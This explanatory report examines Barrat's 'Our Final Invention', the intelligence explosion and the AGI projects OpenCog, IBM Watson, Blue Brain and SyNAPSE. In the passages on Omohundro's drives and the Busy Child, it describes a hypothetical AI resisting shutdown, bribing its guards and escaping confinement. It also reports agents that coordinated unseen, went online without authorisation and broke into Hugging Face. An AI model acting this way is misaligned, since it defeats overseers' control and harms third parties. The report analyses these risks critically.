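# James Barrat on the routes to AGI: cognitive architectures, brain emulation and IBM Watson

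## What was Barrat asking, and why did the route to AGI matter to him?

*Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era* (2013), by the American documentary filmmaker James Barrat, is a book about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks a human can. No such machine existed in 2013. Much of the book is about the people who were trying to build one and what Barrat thought would happen to everyone else if they succeeded.

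Barrat mostly made films on subjects such as Herod's tomb and cave diving, but in 2000 he worked on one about *2001: A Space Odyssey* and interviewed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. He described the three conversations in Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?* Kurzweil foresaw only good from machines smarter than people, and Brooks expected robots to be allies. Clarke thought that humans would probably have to compete with such machines for survival, and that humans would lose. Clarke's view "went against everything I had thought about A.I.", Barrat said. Danaylov (2013), in *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention*, also credits the Clarke interview with turning Barrat from an optimist about AI into a pessimist.

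Barrat, a documentary maker, then interviewed AGI builders, technologists at AI companies and advisers to the US Department of Defense. Ronald Bailey, in Reason's *Is Skynet Inevitable?*, credits him with speaking to all the significant American players in the effort. Such interviews are good evidence of what the builders wanted, who was paying them and whether they had thought about safety. They are much weaker evidence that a particular design will work, since the person explaining it is usually the one most convinced by it.

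Barrat and Ben Goertzel, the AGI researcher behind the OpenCog project, emailed two questions to people who had registered for AGI-11, a conference for AGI researchers. According to Mills, in *AGI-11 survey*, 60 of more than 200 registrants answered. Nearly half expected AGI before 2030, and about 85% thought it would be good for humankind. These respondents had chosen to attend a conference on AGI, and Seth Baum's review for Scientific American, *Our Final Invention* (2013), describes AGI as a small branch of AI at the time, with most AI researchers dismissing the idea of a machine takeover. The field gave some support to Barrat's dates but little to his gloomy conclusion, which was a minority view even in his own sample.

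Barrat sometimes disregarded what his interviewees told him. Peter McCluskey (2014), reviewing *Our Final Invention* on his blog Bayesian Investor, complains that Barrat insisted Google must have an AGI project although Peter Norvig, a senior researcher there, denied it. Barrat's evidence was that Google would find AGI desirable, which doesn't establish that Google was building it. Google did buy the AGI company DeepMind within months of the book's publication, which lends some support to his guess about Google's ambitions.

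### From human-level AI to loss of control

Barrat's case depends on distinguishing three kinds of machine. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, performs well at only one kind of task. AGI has the breadth of a human mind. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far more intelligent than any human. Nearly everything alarming in the book involves ASI, so Barrat needed a reason to think that AGI would lead to it quickly.

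Barrat took the idea of an "intelligence explosion" from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War. In a 1965 paper, Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would therefore design better machines than people could, those machines would design better ones still, and intelligence would rise rapidly. Good added that the machine would have to be docile enough to explain how to control it, a condition people tend to drop when they quote him. In an excerpt from the book, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat describes tracking down Good's former assistant in Virginia, who gave him an autobiographical note Good wrote in 1998. Good had opened the 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depended on building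 such a machine early, but in the note he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". This is the best example of what Barrat's interview method could turn up, and probably nobody else would have found the note.

With Good's idea in place, the argument that Barrat put to Smithsonian magazine runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone builds a machine that matches humans, including at AI research.
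2. The machine uses that ability to improve itself, very quickly, and becomes superintelligent.
3. Whatever goal its makers set, the machine acquires drives to protect itself and to gather resources.
4. People lose control of it, and with it their control of the future.

The third step comes from Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who ran a company called Self-Aware Systems. He predicted that self-improving systems would develop drives for efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity, even if nobody programmed them in. Whatever its task, a machine can't finish it if switched off and will finish it badly if short of energy or money, so a capable enough planner will guard against both. In The Daily Beast's *This is what happens when you teach machines*, Barrat retells Omohundro's example of a self-improving robot told to play one game of chess and then turn itself off.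 Because turning off is irreversible, the robot has reason to check first that the game really took place and that nobody has tricked it. Omohundro told Barrat that, unless instructed otherwise, the robot might judge the question worth "all the resources of humanity".

Two reviewers questioned this step. Silber (2014), in a review of *Our Final Invention*, pointed out that Barrat keeps calling these machines "self-aware" although nobody knows how to program consciousness, and doubted that an unconscious system would plot against anyone. This objection applies more to Barrat's vocabulary than to Omohundro's reasoning. The chess robot needs to represent itself and what happens if it stops running, but it doesn't need to feel anything about it. McCluskey raised the harder problem that a machine clever enough to take over the world might also be clever enough to work out what its makers had meant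 by "win at chess", and act on that. McCluskey could imagine either outcome, and criticized Barrat for picking the answer that suited him without asking why others disagreed.

### The Busy Child

The book opens with a story that runs through all four steps. An AI that its makers call the Busy Child runs on a supercomputer at 36.8 petaflops, which Barrat says is about twice the speed of a human brain. It is rewriting its own program, and each rewrite takes minutes and makes it 3 percent more intelligent, as measured by a catalogue of IQ tests. Its makers expected an intelligence explosion and have disconnected the computer from every network. The AI passes human level, then ten times that level, then a hundred, and after two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any person.

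Barrat then asks the reader to imagine being held prisoner by mice. A captive ASI might offer its human guards cures, riches or protection from a rival nation's ASI. It might also make copies of itself to rehearse every possible escape, and it would need to succeed only once. After escaping, it hides copies of itself in cloud computers, seizes power and water systems, and eventually builds microscopic factories that take the planet apart for materials. That last step relies on speculative nanotechnology. The escape is easier to take seriously now than it was in 2013. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) recount how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity evaluation coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into the AI platform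 Hugging Face. The incident supports Barrat's doubts about confining an AI, but it has little bearing on his intelligence explosion, because the agents weren't rewriting themselves and were nowhere near a thousand times smarter than their makers.

In the explosion, each rewrite makes the machine 3 percent more intelligent, so after *n* rewrites it is 1.03ⁿ times as intelligent as it was at the start. Becoming 1,000 times as intelligent takes about 234 rewrites. If the machine begins the two days at human level, it must rewrite itself about every 12 minutes, doubling its intelligence about every five hours.

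The arithmetic is fine, but the result depends on the gain staying at 3 percent. Barrat assumes that the two-hundredth improvement is no harder to find, relative to the machine's ability, than the first, and that it takes no longer to make and test. Small changes to this assumption greatly change the result. If each gain is one percent smaller than the last, so that 3 percent is followed by 2.97 percent and so on, the machine levels off at just under twenty times its starting intelligence, however long it runs. If each rewrite adds a fixed amount, 3 percent of the original level, instead of compounding, the thousandfold gain takes over nine months. It is also not entirely clear what is being multiplied, because IQ scores rank people against other people, and "a thousand times more intelligent" has no obvious meaning on that scale.

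### Hours, months or years?

McCluskey called the idea that an AGI might become superintelligent in hours the weakest claim in the book. He wrote that many people who had worked on AGI thought it too improbable to deserve much attention, and that Barrat gave them no reason to reconsider. He also wanted to know why Barrat had so little interest in the messier case where an AGI takes years to become superhuman. Silber was more mildly doubtful, saying that AGI might or might not turn quickly into ASI.

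Researchers have since put the question in a form that data can help answer. They use models that, like the Busy Child scenario, hold hardware fixed, and they ask whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating. The key quantity is the return to research effort, *r*. Chan and colleagues explain that once AI does all the research, improvements enlarge the automated workforce while the remaining ideas get harder to find. If *r* is below 1, the second effect is stronger and progress fades. If *r* is above 1, progress speeds up. If *r* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and progress continues at a constant rate, as it does in Barrat's story. The Busy Child is therefore a borderline case that doesn't accelerate in percentage terms, and it is frightening because each 3 percent improvement takes only 12 minutes.

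Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else limited progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. They acknowledge that other limits might apply, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. Training runs can take three months or more, much longer than a rewrite every few minutes would allow.

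Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is more doubtful, and splits the return in two. Efficiency is how much research an AI produces per unit of computing on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Efficiency without capability eventually stalls on the tasks that still need people, and capability without efficiency spreads the same computers over more and more work. An explosion therefore needs both of these to exceed 1:

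- efficiency return = λη / β
- capability return = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Here β is how fast ideas get harder to find, and λ discounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. When the technology advances by 1 percent, η is the percentage rise in output per unit of computing, and μ is the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only humans can do. The last term, σ, is how easily one research task can substitute for another. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency, just above the threshold, and 3.45 for capability. Both are very uncertain, and an explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. The model covers only the computing that runs the automated researchers, so the 49% figure doesn't account for the possibility that a shortage of computing for training or experiments stops the process.

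The intelligence explosion is a more respectable hypothesis now than when McCluskey wrote, but the two-day version still has no support. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the fast view as human-level AIs producing a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in under a year. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from the research group Forethought, takes a position between the sceptics and those who expect extremely rapid and sustained gains.

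### Why the first project mattered

Takeoff speed determines how much it matters who builds AGI first. Barrat thought that if a machine can go from human level to a thousand times human level over a weekend, the second-placed project is irrelevant, and so are any safeguards the winner hadn't already built. The first self-improving AI to get out "is already the winner", he wrote, and its makers are merely the first people to meet the Busy Child. If the climb takes years, other projects can catch up and people have time to notice mistakes. McCluskey was right that a takeover by the first AGI is less plausible in that case.

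On Barrat's assumptions, any of the competing projects could turn out to be the last important decision humans make. He told Smithsonian magazine that AGI was "job number one" for Google, IBM, the US defence research agency DARPA and several smaller companies, with profit as the main motive. He cared who was paying for each project and whether its makers would be able to understand what they had made.

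The route probably also affects how fast an AGI could improve itself, although this is left out of the Busy Child story. Rewriting itself every 12 minutes is more plausible for a program written in editable code than for a copied brain, or for any system that acquires its abilities through months of training.

The projects in this report fall into three groups. Cognitive architectures, such as Goertzel's OpenCog, were attempts to combine memory, reasoning, learning and attention in one software design that would work as a whole mind. Brain reverse-engineering, which included the Blue Brain simulation project and DARPA's SyNAPSE chip programme, meant finding out how brain circuits compute and building machines on the same principles. The third group was commercial systems, above all Watson, which had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and which IBM had strong financial reasons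 to keep improving.

None of these was close to general intelligence in 2013. The AI people encountered was narrow, such as Siri or Amazon's recommendations, which were based on what else the buyers of an item tended to buy. Neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples and are loosely modelled on brain cells, were already recognising speech and handwriting and helping to judge credit applications, generally with separate training for each task. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, arrived several years later.

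## Could AGI be assembled from software? OpenCog and IBM's Watson

A cognitive architecture is a single program meant to work as a whole mind. Its designer has to specify every part and then get the parts working together. John Laird, who co-created an early architecture called Soar, told an IBM panel that control was part of the difficulty, because a system with many parts still has to behave coherently and adapt as the world changes.

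OpenCog is the architecture most closely connected to Barrat's book, since its founder, Ben Goertzel, ran the AGI-11 survey with Barrat. Goertzel's *CogPrime* (2012) sets out the design that OpenCog's programmers were trying to implement. Goertzel drew on cognitive psychology but had no interest in copying the brain's circuits. He thought it plausible that the finished program would reach human-level intelligence and surpass it in some respects.

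### The CogPrime design

CogPrime's main parts share one store of knowledge, a graph in which nodes represent concepts or objects and links represent relations between them. A link from "bird" to "can fly" has two numbers, strength and confidence. Strength is the estimated probability that a bird can fly, and confidence reflects how much evidence supports that estimate. Nodes also have a strength and a confidence, and the strength of the "bird" node represents how common birds are in the current context.

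The reasoning component is called Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN). When it finds a link from A to B and another from B to C, it can add a link from A to C and calculate the new link's strength. Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, gives the standard formula:

s(AC) = s(AB)s(BC) + (1 − s(AB)) × (s(C) − s(B)s(BC)) / (1 − s(B))

Suppose a park has 100 animals. Thirty are birds, and 27 of the birds can fly. In all, 50 of the animals can fly, including bats and insects. Some of the animals live in an oak, and 80 percent of the oak's residents are birds. What share of the residents can fly? Here A is living in the oak, B is being a bird and C is being able to fly, so s(AB) = 0.8, s(BC) = 0.9, s(B) = 0.3 and s(C) = 0.5.

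The first term of the formula covers the birds in the oak and comes to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The second covers the other 20 percent of residents. About 33 percent of the park's animals that aren't birds can fly (23 of 70), so it adds 0.2 × 0.33, or about 0.07. The answer is 0.79.

This is exactly right only if living in the oak makes no difference to flying, both among birds and among non-birds. The true figure is 0.72 if the oak's other residents are all squirrels, and 0.92 if they are all bees. Goertzel concedes that the assumption is crude, but adds that other probabilistic methods make similar ones. He also lists an alternative PLN formula, which gives 0.72 here, and the formula from Pei Wang's rival system NARS, which gives 0.73 without using base rates such as s(B).

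Disagreements of that size probably don't matter much in a single step, but long chains are more of a problem. When base rates are very uncertain, Goertzel approximates the confidence of a conclusion by multiplying the confidences of its premises, so a chain of ten links at 0.9 each ends at about 0.35. A large graph also contains too many possible chains to try them all, so the system has to pick the promising ones.

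CogPrime handles this with an artificial economy called ECAN. Each item in the graph has two kinds of importance, one that determines how much processor time it gets and one that determines whether it stays in memory. Importance spreads along links, so processing one tower makes other towers more important too. Another component, MOSES, learns procedures by evolution. It generates many small programs, scores them against a goal and builds new ones from the best. Goertzel also wanted an internal simulator for remembered and imagined events, and a deep-learning system for sight and movement.

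### Cognitive synergy

None of these components was supposed to be intelligent by itself. Goertzel argued that AI researchers already had plenty of good algorithms but lacked "cognitive synergy", an arrangement in which each process can call on the others when it gets stuck. In his running example, an agent wants to build something out of blocks that will surprise Bob. MOSES can evolve candidate building procedures, while the simulator tries each one out so the agent can estimate Bob's reaction. Attention spreads to towers the agent has built before and to people who have seen them. The evolutionary search would be far too slow if it started from random block piles, and the reasoner would have too much to process if it considered every memory.

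The idea is attractive, and the brain is some evidence for it, since the brain's parts evolved to work closely together. But Goertzel describes his argument as qualitative. He doesn't estimate how much one component speeds up another, or explain why five processes that each face a combinatorial explosion should cancel one another's explosions instead of passing them on to each other. The prediction is also very hard to test, because it applies to a complete CogPrime system with suitable experience of a rich environment. A disappointing result from an incomplete system hardly counts against it.

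Only a half-built version of OpenCog existed. In 2007 and 2008 programmers used it to run virtual dogs, which learned tricks by imitation and reward and responded to simple English. Goertzel says they weren't close to real dogs in intelligence. In 2009 and 2010, experiments with a small humanoid robot, the Nao, connected OpenCog to separate perception software in what he calls an extremely simplistic way. By 2012 the team was working on characters in a Minecraft-like world, which it hoped would watch someone build steps to reach a high object and then work out that a ladder would also do. People had also used individual components commercially, such as MOSES in genetics and financial prediction, but this is narrow AI and provides little evidence about synergy.

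Goertzel attributed the slow progress mostly to a lack of money. In his blog post *What would it take to move rapidly* (2010), he expected funding for "a handful of people" to work on an OpenCog application for two years. Beyond that, he had some graduate students at Xiamen University and whatever improvements his company Novamente could pay for through client work. People kept asking him whether he needed an "AGI Manhattan Project" or something smaller.

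Lack of money plausibly explains why the software was not finished, but it gives less reason to think that the finished software would have worked. It is unclear what Barrat thought of OpenCog's chances. When Science Book a Day (2013) asked him for real-world examples of AGI, he replied that none existed yet and then discussed Watson, Google and Europe's Blue Brain project, without mentioning OpenCog. All three were heavily funded, which fits his view that money would decide the race.

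### Goertzel's answer to the fear of AGI

Goertzel and Barrat disagreed about whether success would be a disaster. In October 2010 Goertzel published a reply to what he called the "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He attributed the idea to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that had helped fund OpenCog's launch in 2008. Commenters on his blog had been telling him they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) reposted his reply.

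Goertzel couldn't find a careful statement of the argument, so he wrote his own. In his version, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Human values are complex and fragile, so a near copy of them might go badly wrong. An AGI is fairly likely to improve itself explosively, and unless somebody has proved its design safe, it will probably emerge with no respect for human life. Goertzel found the first claim reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. Human values have changed a great deal over history, which he took as a sign that they are robust. He thought an explosion was possible but very unlikely before some AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual.

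His alternative was to build artificial toddlers, lab helpers and robot maids, and to develop a theory of AGI ethics by studying how they behaved. Humanity could then decide whether to go further. He worried more about "nasty humans" misusing early AGIs than about the AGIs themselves. He also thought delay would harm people, since AGI might cure diseases, and he accused those who held back beneficial AGI of "killing my grandma" over speculative fears.

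The point about gradual progress is a decent objection to the Busy Child story, in which the makers get two days. But it depends on people stopping to look at the toddlers before building the adults, and Goertzel wrote in the same essay that the race wouldn't voluntarily halt. He also strongly suspected that any AGI running on realistic hardware would have "a nontrivial degree of fundamental unpredictability", which is close to Barrat's worry about machines whose makers don't understand them. Two years later, the claims listed in Goertzel's CogPrime paper included that such a system should reliably behave more ethically than any human being, and that a sufficiently advanced one should be able to "radically self-improve". It's hard to see how anyone could be confident of the first claim given the second and the unpredictability.

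Goertzel has remained an optimist. Much later, in *Dr Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira*, Shapira told him that two agents sharing one world can have incompatible goals. Goertzel called this "a very childish and irrelevant way to look at the universe", which does little to answer Omohundro's argument about resources.

### How Watson answered a clue

IBM's Watson was also an assembly of many components, but IBM built it for a single job, playing the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Contestants hear a clue and race to press a buzzer. A right answer wins the clue's value and a wrong one loses it, so players must judge when not to answer. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) estimated that a machine would need to answer about 70 percent of clues, with more than 80 percent of its answers correct, in roughly three seconds each. IBM's existing question-answering system fell far short, getting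 13 percent right when it attempted every clue in a test set.

The replacement was a method called DeepQA. One of the team's examples is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", whose answer is Nixon.

Watson first analysed the clue's grammar and looked for the word that indicated what kind of answer to give. Here that word is "he", which suggests only that the answer is a man. Watson then searched its stored encyclopedias, news articles and other texts (it had no internet connection during play) and extracted several hundred candidate answers. The team tuned this stage to include many candidates because Watson couldn't choose an answer that wasn't on the list. For 85 percent of questions, the right answer was in the top 250. A quick filter then cut the list to about 100.

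For each surviving candidate, Watson searched again for passages containing both the candidate and the words of the clue, such as "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 scoring programs then rated the evidence. A scorer that counts shared words can't distinguish Nixon from Ford, because both names appear in the same sentence as the right date. Another scorer, which compares who did what to whom, rates Nixon higher because the clue describes the person pardoned. Other scorers checked dates and geography. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in 1594, a date check eliminated Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and left Cervantes.

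Finally, Watson merged duplicate answers, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined each candidate's scores into one confidence figure. Machine learning on old questions with known answers had set the weight of each score. Watson buzzed if the top candidate's confidence figure was high enough, given the state of the game.

The confidence figure mattered almost as much as the answers. Ferrucci and colleagues describe a system that knows the answer to only 40 percent of clues. If it could tell exactly which ones it knew, it could attempt half the clues and get 80 percent of those right, whereas a system that couldn't tell at all would get 40 percent right however few it attempted. By 2010 Watson was attempting 70 percent of clues and getting about 85 percent of those right. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, had averaged 92 percent correct on the 62 percent of clues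 he got to answer. Answering a single question originally took two hours on one processor, and the team cut this to three to five seconds by spreading the work over 2,500 cores.

### The match, and what Watson lacked

IBM recorded the match at its research laboratory in January 2011, and it aired a month later (Ferrucci, 2013). Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000, and Brad Rutter, the other champion, with $21,600. Two games are too few to measure anyone's ability precisely, as Ferrucci and colleagues had warned beforehand, but their results on thousands of test clues make it unlikely that Watson was just lucky.

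Watson's best-known mistake came at the end of the first game. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue asked for the city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. The answer is Chicago, with O'Hare and Midway. Watson answered "Toronto", followed by a row of question marks to show its low confidence. Its betting worked well, because it had bet only $947 and so limited the damage. But a person who knew nothing about airports would still have ruled out Toronto. Watson treated the category as weak evidence, which is sensible on a show where many category titles are puns, and it didn't understand the question well enough to catch the mistake.

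Barrat told Science Book a Day that Watson was "the first member of a new ecology, cognitive computers", and that such machines are "designed from the ground up to work like a brain". He also predicted that human-level intelligence at computer prices would be the hottest commodity in history. So he saw Watson both as a step towards AGI and as a sign of what companies would pay for. His economic claim has held up far better than his comparison with the brain. Nothing in DeepQA resembles a brain, and Barrat may have been misled by IBM's use of "cognitive computing" for both Watson and its separate work on brain-inspired chips.

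David Ferrucci, who led the Watson team, was more careful. When Shermer (2012) asked him whether Watson knew that it had won, Ferrucci said that it did, "Because I told it that it won." The joke was accurate, since Watson could store the fact of its victory like any other fact but had no use for it. Ferrucci later left IBM and in 2015 founded Elemental Cognition, a company that aimed to improve computers' understanding of language, which suggests he thought Watson lacked this. But in an interview with the writer Martin Ford, he rejected the idea that AGI requires an enormous breakthrough, and said "I think we do know how to do it".

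Ferrucci and colleagues tested DeepQA on questions from a government-run research competition, which were simpler in form than *Jeopardy!* clues. Without adaptation, it got about 35 percent right. After the team added suitable components and retrained the ranking, it got over 60 percent, beating systems designed for that competition. The test showed that DeepQA could be adapted, but only from one kind of short factual question to another, and engineers supplied the new parts.

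### What became of them

Medicine was Watson's big commercial test, and it went badly. IBM's *AAAI Talk on Cognitive Computing* (2013) had said that the lessons from *Jeopardy!* included that DeepQA handled single-sentence queries well and depended heavily on the quality of its content. A patient's records are much longer than a sentence and often incomplete. Doctors may also disagree about the right treatment, so there is no clean answer key from which to learn the weights. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas shelved its Watson project after spending about $62 million. In 2022 IBM sold Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. IBM revived the Watson name in 2023 for watsonx, a platform built around large language models (LLMs).

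Ferrucci's team wasn't trying to build AGI, so Watson can't really have failed at it. Watson did what IBM designed it to do, but it disappointed as a business, and LLMs later overtook it at open-ended question answering. It also showed that integration can work, because its gains came from combining more than a hundred techniques, with no single algorithm dominating. But the team could run over 5,500 experiments in three years and check every change against thousands of clues with known answers. OpenCog had no comparable test for general intelligence, so its developers couldn't reliably tell whether a new component was helping.

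OpenCog stalled, and its public page for the original PLN code now carries the notice "The lead developer has walked away from the project." Goertzel and his colleagues moved on to a rebuilt version, Hyperon. In *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), they present it as broad enough to reach human-level AGI and beyond, and dismiss current LLMs, and anything centred on them, as too simplistic to do so. Since then, Hyperon has produced mostly software infrastructure and theory. Goertzel's 2024 paper, for instance, uses approximation and small calculations to compare the basic inference formulas of PLN and NARS, some 16 years after the first book on PLN. No Hyperon system has shown anything like the general competence he predicted for CogPrime.

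According to the same 2024 paper, LLMs fail at logical reasoning in "glaring and well-documented ways". That criticism is less convincing now, and so is one of the three hypotheses behind CogPrime, that nobody had found a single algorithm or approach from which the high-level structures of intelligence would emerge. Training one kind of neural network on enormous amounts of text has produced much broader abilities than OpenCog did. But developers now add memory, search and other tools to LLMs, so Goertzel may have been partly right that a capable system needs several parts. His stronger claim, that the particular parts of CogPrime would together form a mind, remains untested because nobody has finished building CogPrime.

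## Could AGI come from copying the brain? Blue Brain and SyNAPSE

Watson's builders had a deadline and, according to an interview in Scientific American, felt that decoding human thought would probably take decades. Another IBM team, led by the computer scientist Dharmendra Modha, was using DARPA money to design chips that worked more like brains. In Switzerland, the neuroscientist Henry Markram was simulating rat brain tissue on an IBM supercomputer.

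People called all of this reverse-engineering the brain, but the projects had different aims. Markram wanted to simulate tissue in biological detail, down to the electrical currents in each cell's branches. Other researchers wanted the brain's algorithms, the procedures by which it sees, remembers and learns, and didn't mind if the program looked nothing like tissue. Modha's team was building neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons, largely because brains use so little power. Success at one of these needn't bring success at another, because a perfect simulation could leave its makers with no idea how it worked, and an efficient chip would still need a useful program to run.

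Whole brain emulation, a more ambitious approach, means copying a particular person's brain into a computer in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. The copy should have that person's memories and attitudes. Barrat writes in the introduction to his book that a superintelligence ruling over humanity might be somebody's copied and enhanced brain. Ben Goertzel thought emulation was physically possible but very far off. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3*, he explains that nobody can scan the mind out of a living brain, or slice and scan a dead brain and then reconstruct its dynamics.

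### The brain as proof

The brain is an attractive model for AGI because it already works, whereas Goertzel could only hope that CogPrime's parts would add up to a mind. In the excerpt on I. J. Good, Barrat argues from the Church-Turing hypothesis, which he describes as the idea that a Turing machine can compute anything an algorithm can. If brain processes amount to an algorithm, a computer can run them too, and Barrat thinks only something "mystical or magical" about thought would prevent it.

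This is a good argument that AGI is possible but a poor guide to when it will arrive, because an algorithm can exist without anybody being able to find it. Barrat tried to address this by comparing the brain with things that supercomputers already model, such as weather systems and nuclear detonations. He judges the brain's complexity to be "in the same ballpark", in a passage quoted in Silber's review of *Our Final Invention*.

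Silber replied that modelling something isn't the same as reproducing it, since a simulated storm isn't a storm. But a simulated calculator really does add, and intelligence may be more like adding than raining. The comparison with weather forecasting has a different weakness. Forecasters know the equations for moving air and can check their forecasts the next day. Neuroscientists have decent equations for a single neuron, but they don't know what values to put into them for billions of different cells and trillions of connections, and a faster computer doesn't supply those values.

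Barrat's optimism about the science was fairly common at the time. Sejnowski (2010) reported predictions that the first results of reverse-engineering the brain would arrive within the decade, and found this increasingly plausible. Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain?* (2013) reported Ray Kurzweil's forecast that a functioning artificial brain would exist by 2029. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2013), a review of Barrat's book, described direct emulation of the brain's structure as one of two plausible ways that growing computer power could produce AGI.

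John (2016), in *James Barrat’s “Our Final Invention”*, names Richard Granger, a neuroscientist at Dartmouth College, as one of the experts behind Barrat's book. It is unclear which of Barrat's arguments came from Granger. In *How Brains Are Built*, Granger (2011) credits the field with great advances in artificial hearing, vision and prosthetics, but lists language, complex associations and the organisation of learned experience as unexplained. He says people will be able to build systems with such abilities once they fully understand and reconstruct the pathways responsible. This demanding condition makes the route look slower than Barrat's "ballpark" does.

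Barrat's example of someone extracting algorithms is the neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg, who works out what each region of the cerebral cortex contributes to thinking and builds an artificial neural network to model it. The models had some success at processing motion and speech and detecting shapes. When Barrat was writing, Grossberg was exploring how to link them together, the same integration problem OpenCog had.

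### Blue Brain's piece of rat cortex

Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. Ten years later, he and about 80 colleagues published its best-known result, a simulation of a piece of a young rat's somatosensory cortex, the area that handles touch. The piece was about a third of a cubic millimetre and had roughly 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other.

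The team recorded from thousands of neurons, sorted them into 55 types by shape and layer, and used software to pack digital versions into the volume at realistic densities, so the model didn't copy any particular rat. The software marked a possible synapse wherever a branch of one neuron passed close to another, then deleted most of these until the rest matched the statistics available from experiments. Experimenters had measured only a small fraction of the roughly 3,000 possible pairings of sending and receiving types, so the software used general rules for most of the wiring. Finally, it divided every neuron into short segments and calculated the voltage in each one from the ions crossing its membrane.

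The model got some things right without anyone tuning it for them. When the team changed the calcium level, the simulated tissue switched between firing in synchronised waves and firing more independently. Some neurons fired in step with the activity around them and others did not, as experimenters had seen in living animals. This is decent evidence that the method captured something real about cortex. But the simulated tissue had no blood vessels, glia (the brain's supporting cells) or body, its synapses didn't learn, and it performed no task. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many as the model.

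Scientific American's *Big Neuroscience* warns that what scientists know about molecules, cells and circuits is often inadequate or wrong, so layering one assumption on another can produce "an elaborate software fantasy world". Markram answered that his team could keep revising the software as experimental results came in. Revision works for mistakes that show up in the output, but a simulation with so many adjustable details can also give the right output for the wrong reasons.

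The dispute grew as funding increased. In 2013 the European Union chose the Human Brain Project, Markram's plan to scale up to an entire human brain, for up to €1 billion in funding over ten years. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed a protest letter the next year. Freethought Blogs' *What are you going to simulate?* (2014) quotes one signatory, Alexandre Pouget of Geneva University, who warned that Europe thought it was investing in neuroscience, but "It's an IT project." The post predicts that the project will fail because nobody knows what the computer is supposed to simulate.

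Markram soon lost control of the Human Brain Project, which ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain. Blue Brain's later cortical model had 4.2 million neurons and about 14 billion synapses. The project closed at the end of 2024, and a non-profit, the Open Brain Institute, took over its tools. In 2025 American and Japanese researchers used Japan's Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. These simulations are useful for studying seizures or brain rhythms, but none has produced general intelligence, or even the intelligence of a mouse.

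### SyNAPSE and the cat

DARPA started SyNAPSE (Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics) in 2008 to develop electronics that could scale to the size of a biological brain. The programme description, which Modha posted on his blog (dmodha, 2008), called for simultaneous work on hardware, architecture, simulation and virtual environments for training and testing the machines. IBM's long-term goal was a system with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that would draw one kilowatt and fit into two litres.

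Barrat understandably took this for an AGI project. IBM (2008) contrasted its "cognitive computing" with earlier AI research on separate aspects of intelligence, and promised "holistic intelligent machines" that would combine them. In *The Day that Changed Everything for Cognitive Computing Pioneer Dharmendra Modha* (2017), Modha describes a more modest aim, saying that the question was always "how can we complement today's computers?"

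Before Modha's team had chips, it simulated large networks on supercomputers. In November 2009 it announced a simulation with 1.6 billion neurons and nearly 9 trillion synapses, more than a cat's cortex has. The simulation ran several hundred times slower than a living brain, even on a computer with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory.

Each simulated neuron was far simpler than one of Markram's. It was a "point neuron", which has no branches, only a voltage that goes up and down. The plainest kind, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, updates its voltage at every tick of the clock:

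V(new) = V(old) + Σ wᵢsᵢ − λ

Here sᵢ is 1 if input *i* has just fired and 0 if it hasn't, wᵢ is the strength of its connection, and λ is a constant leak. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V goes back to zero. Suppose the threshold is 10, the leak is 1, and two inputs have strengths 4 and 3. If both fire, V rises from 0 to 6. If only the stronger one fires at the next tick, V rises to 9. If only the weaker one then fires, V reaches 11 and the neuron fires. The cat-scale simulation used a slightly more complex model, with a second variable that tracks the neuron's recovery after firing.

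In a furious letter to IBM's chief technology officer, which he copied to journalists, Markram called the announcement a hoax and wrote that the simulation wasn't even close to an ant's brain. He complained that point neurons leave out the branches, the ion channels and almost everything else. He added that people had been running such simulations for decades under the name of artificial neural networks.

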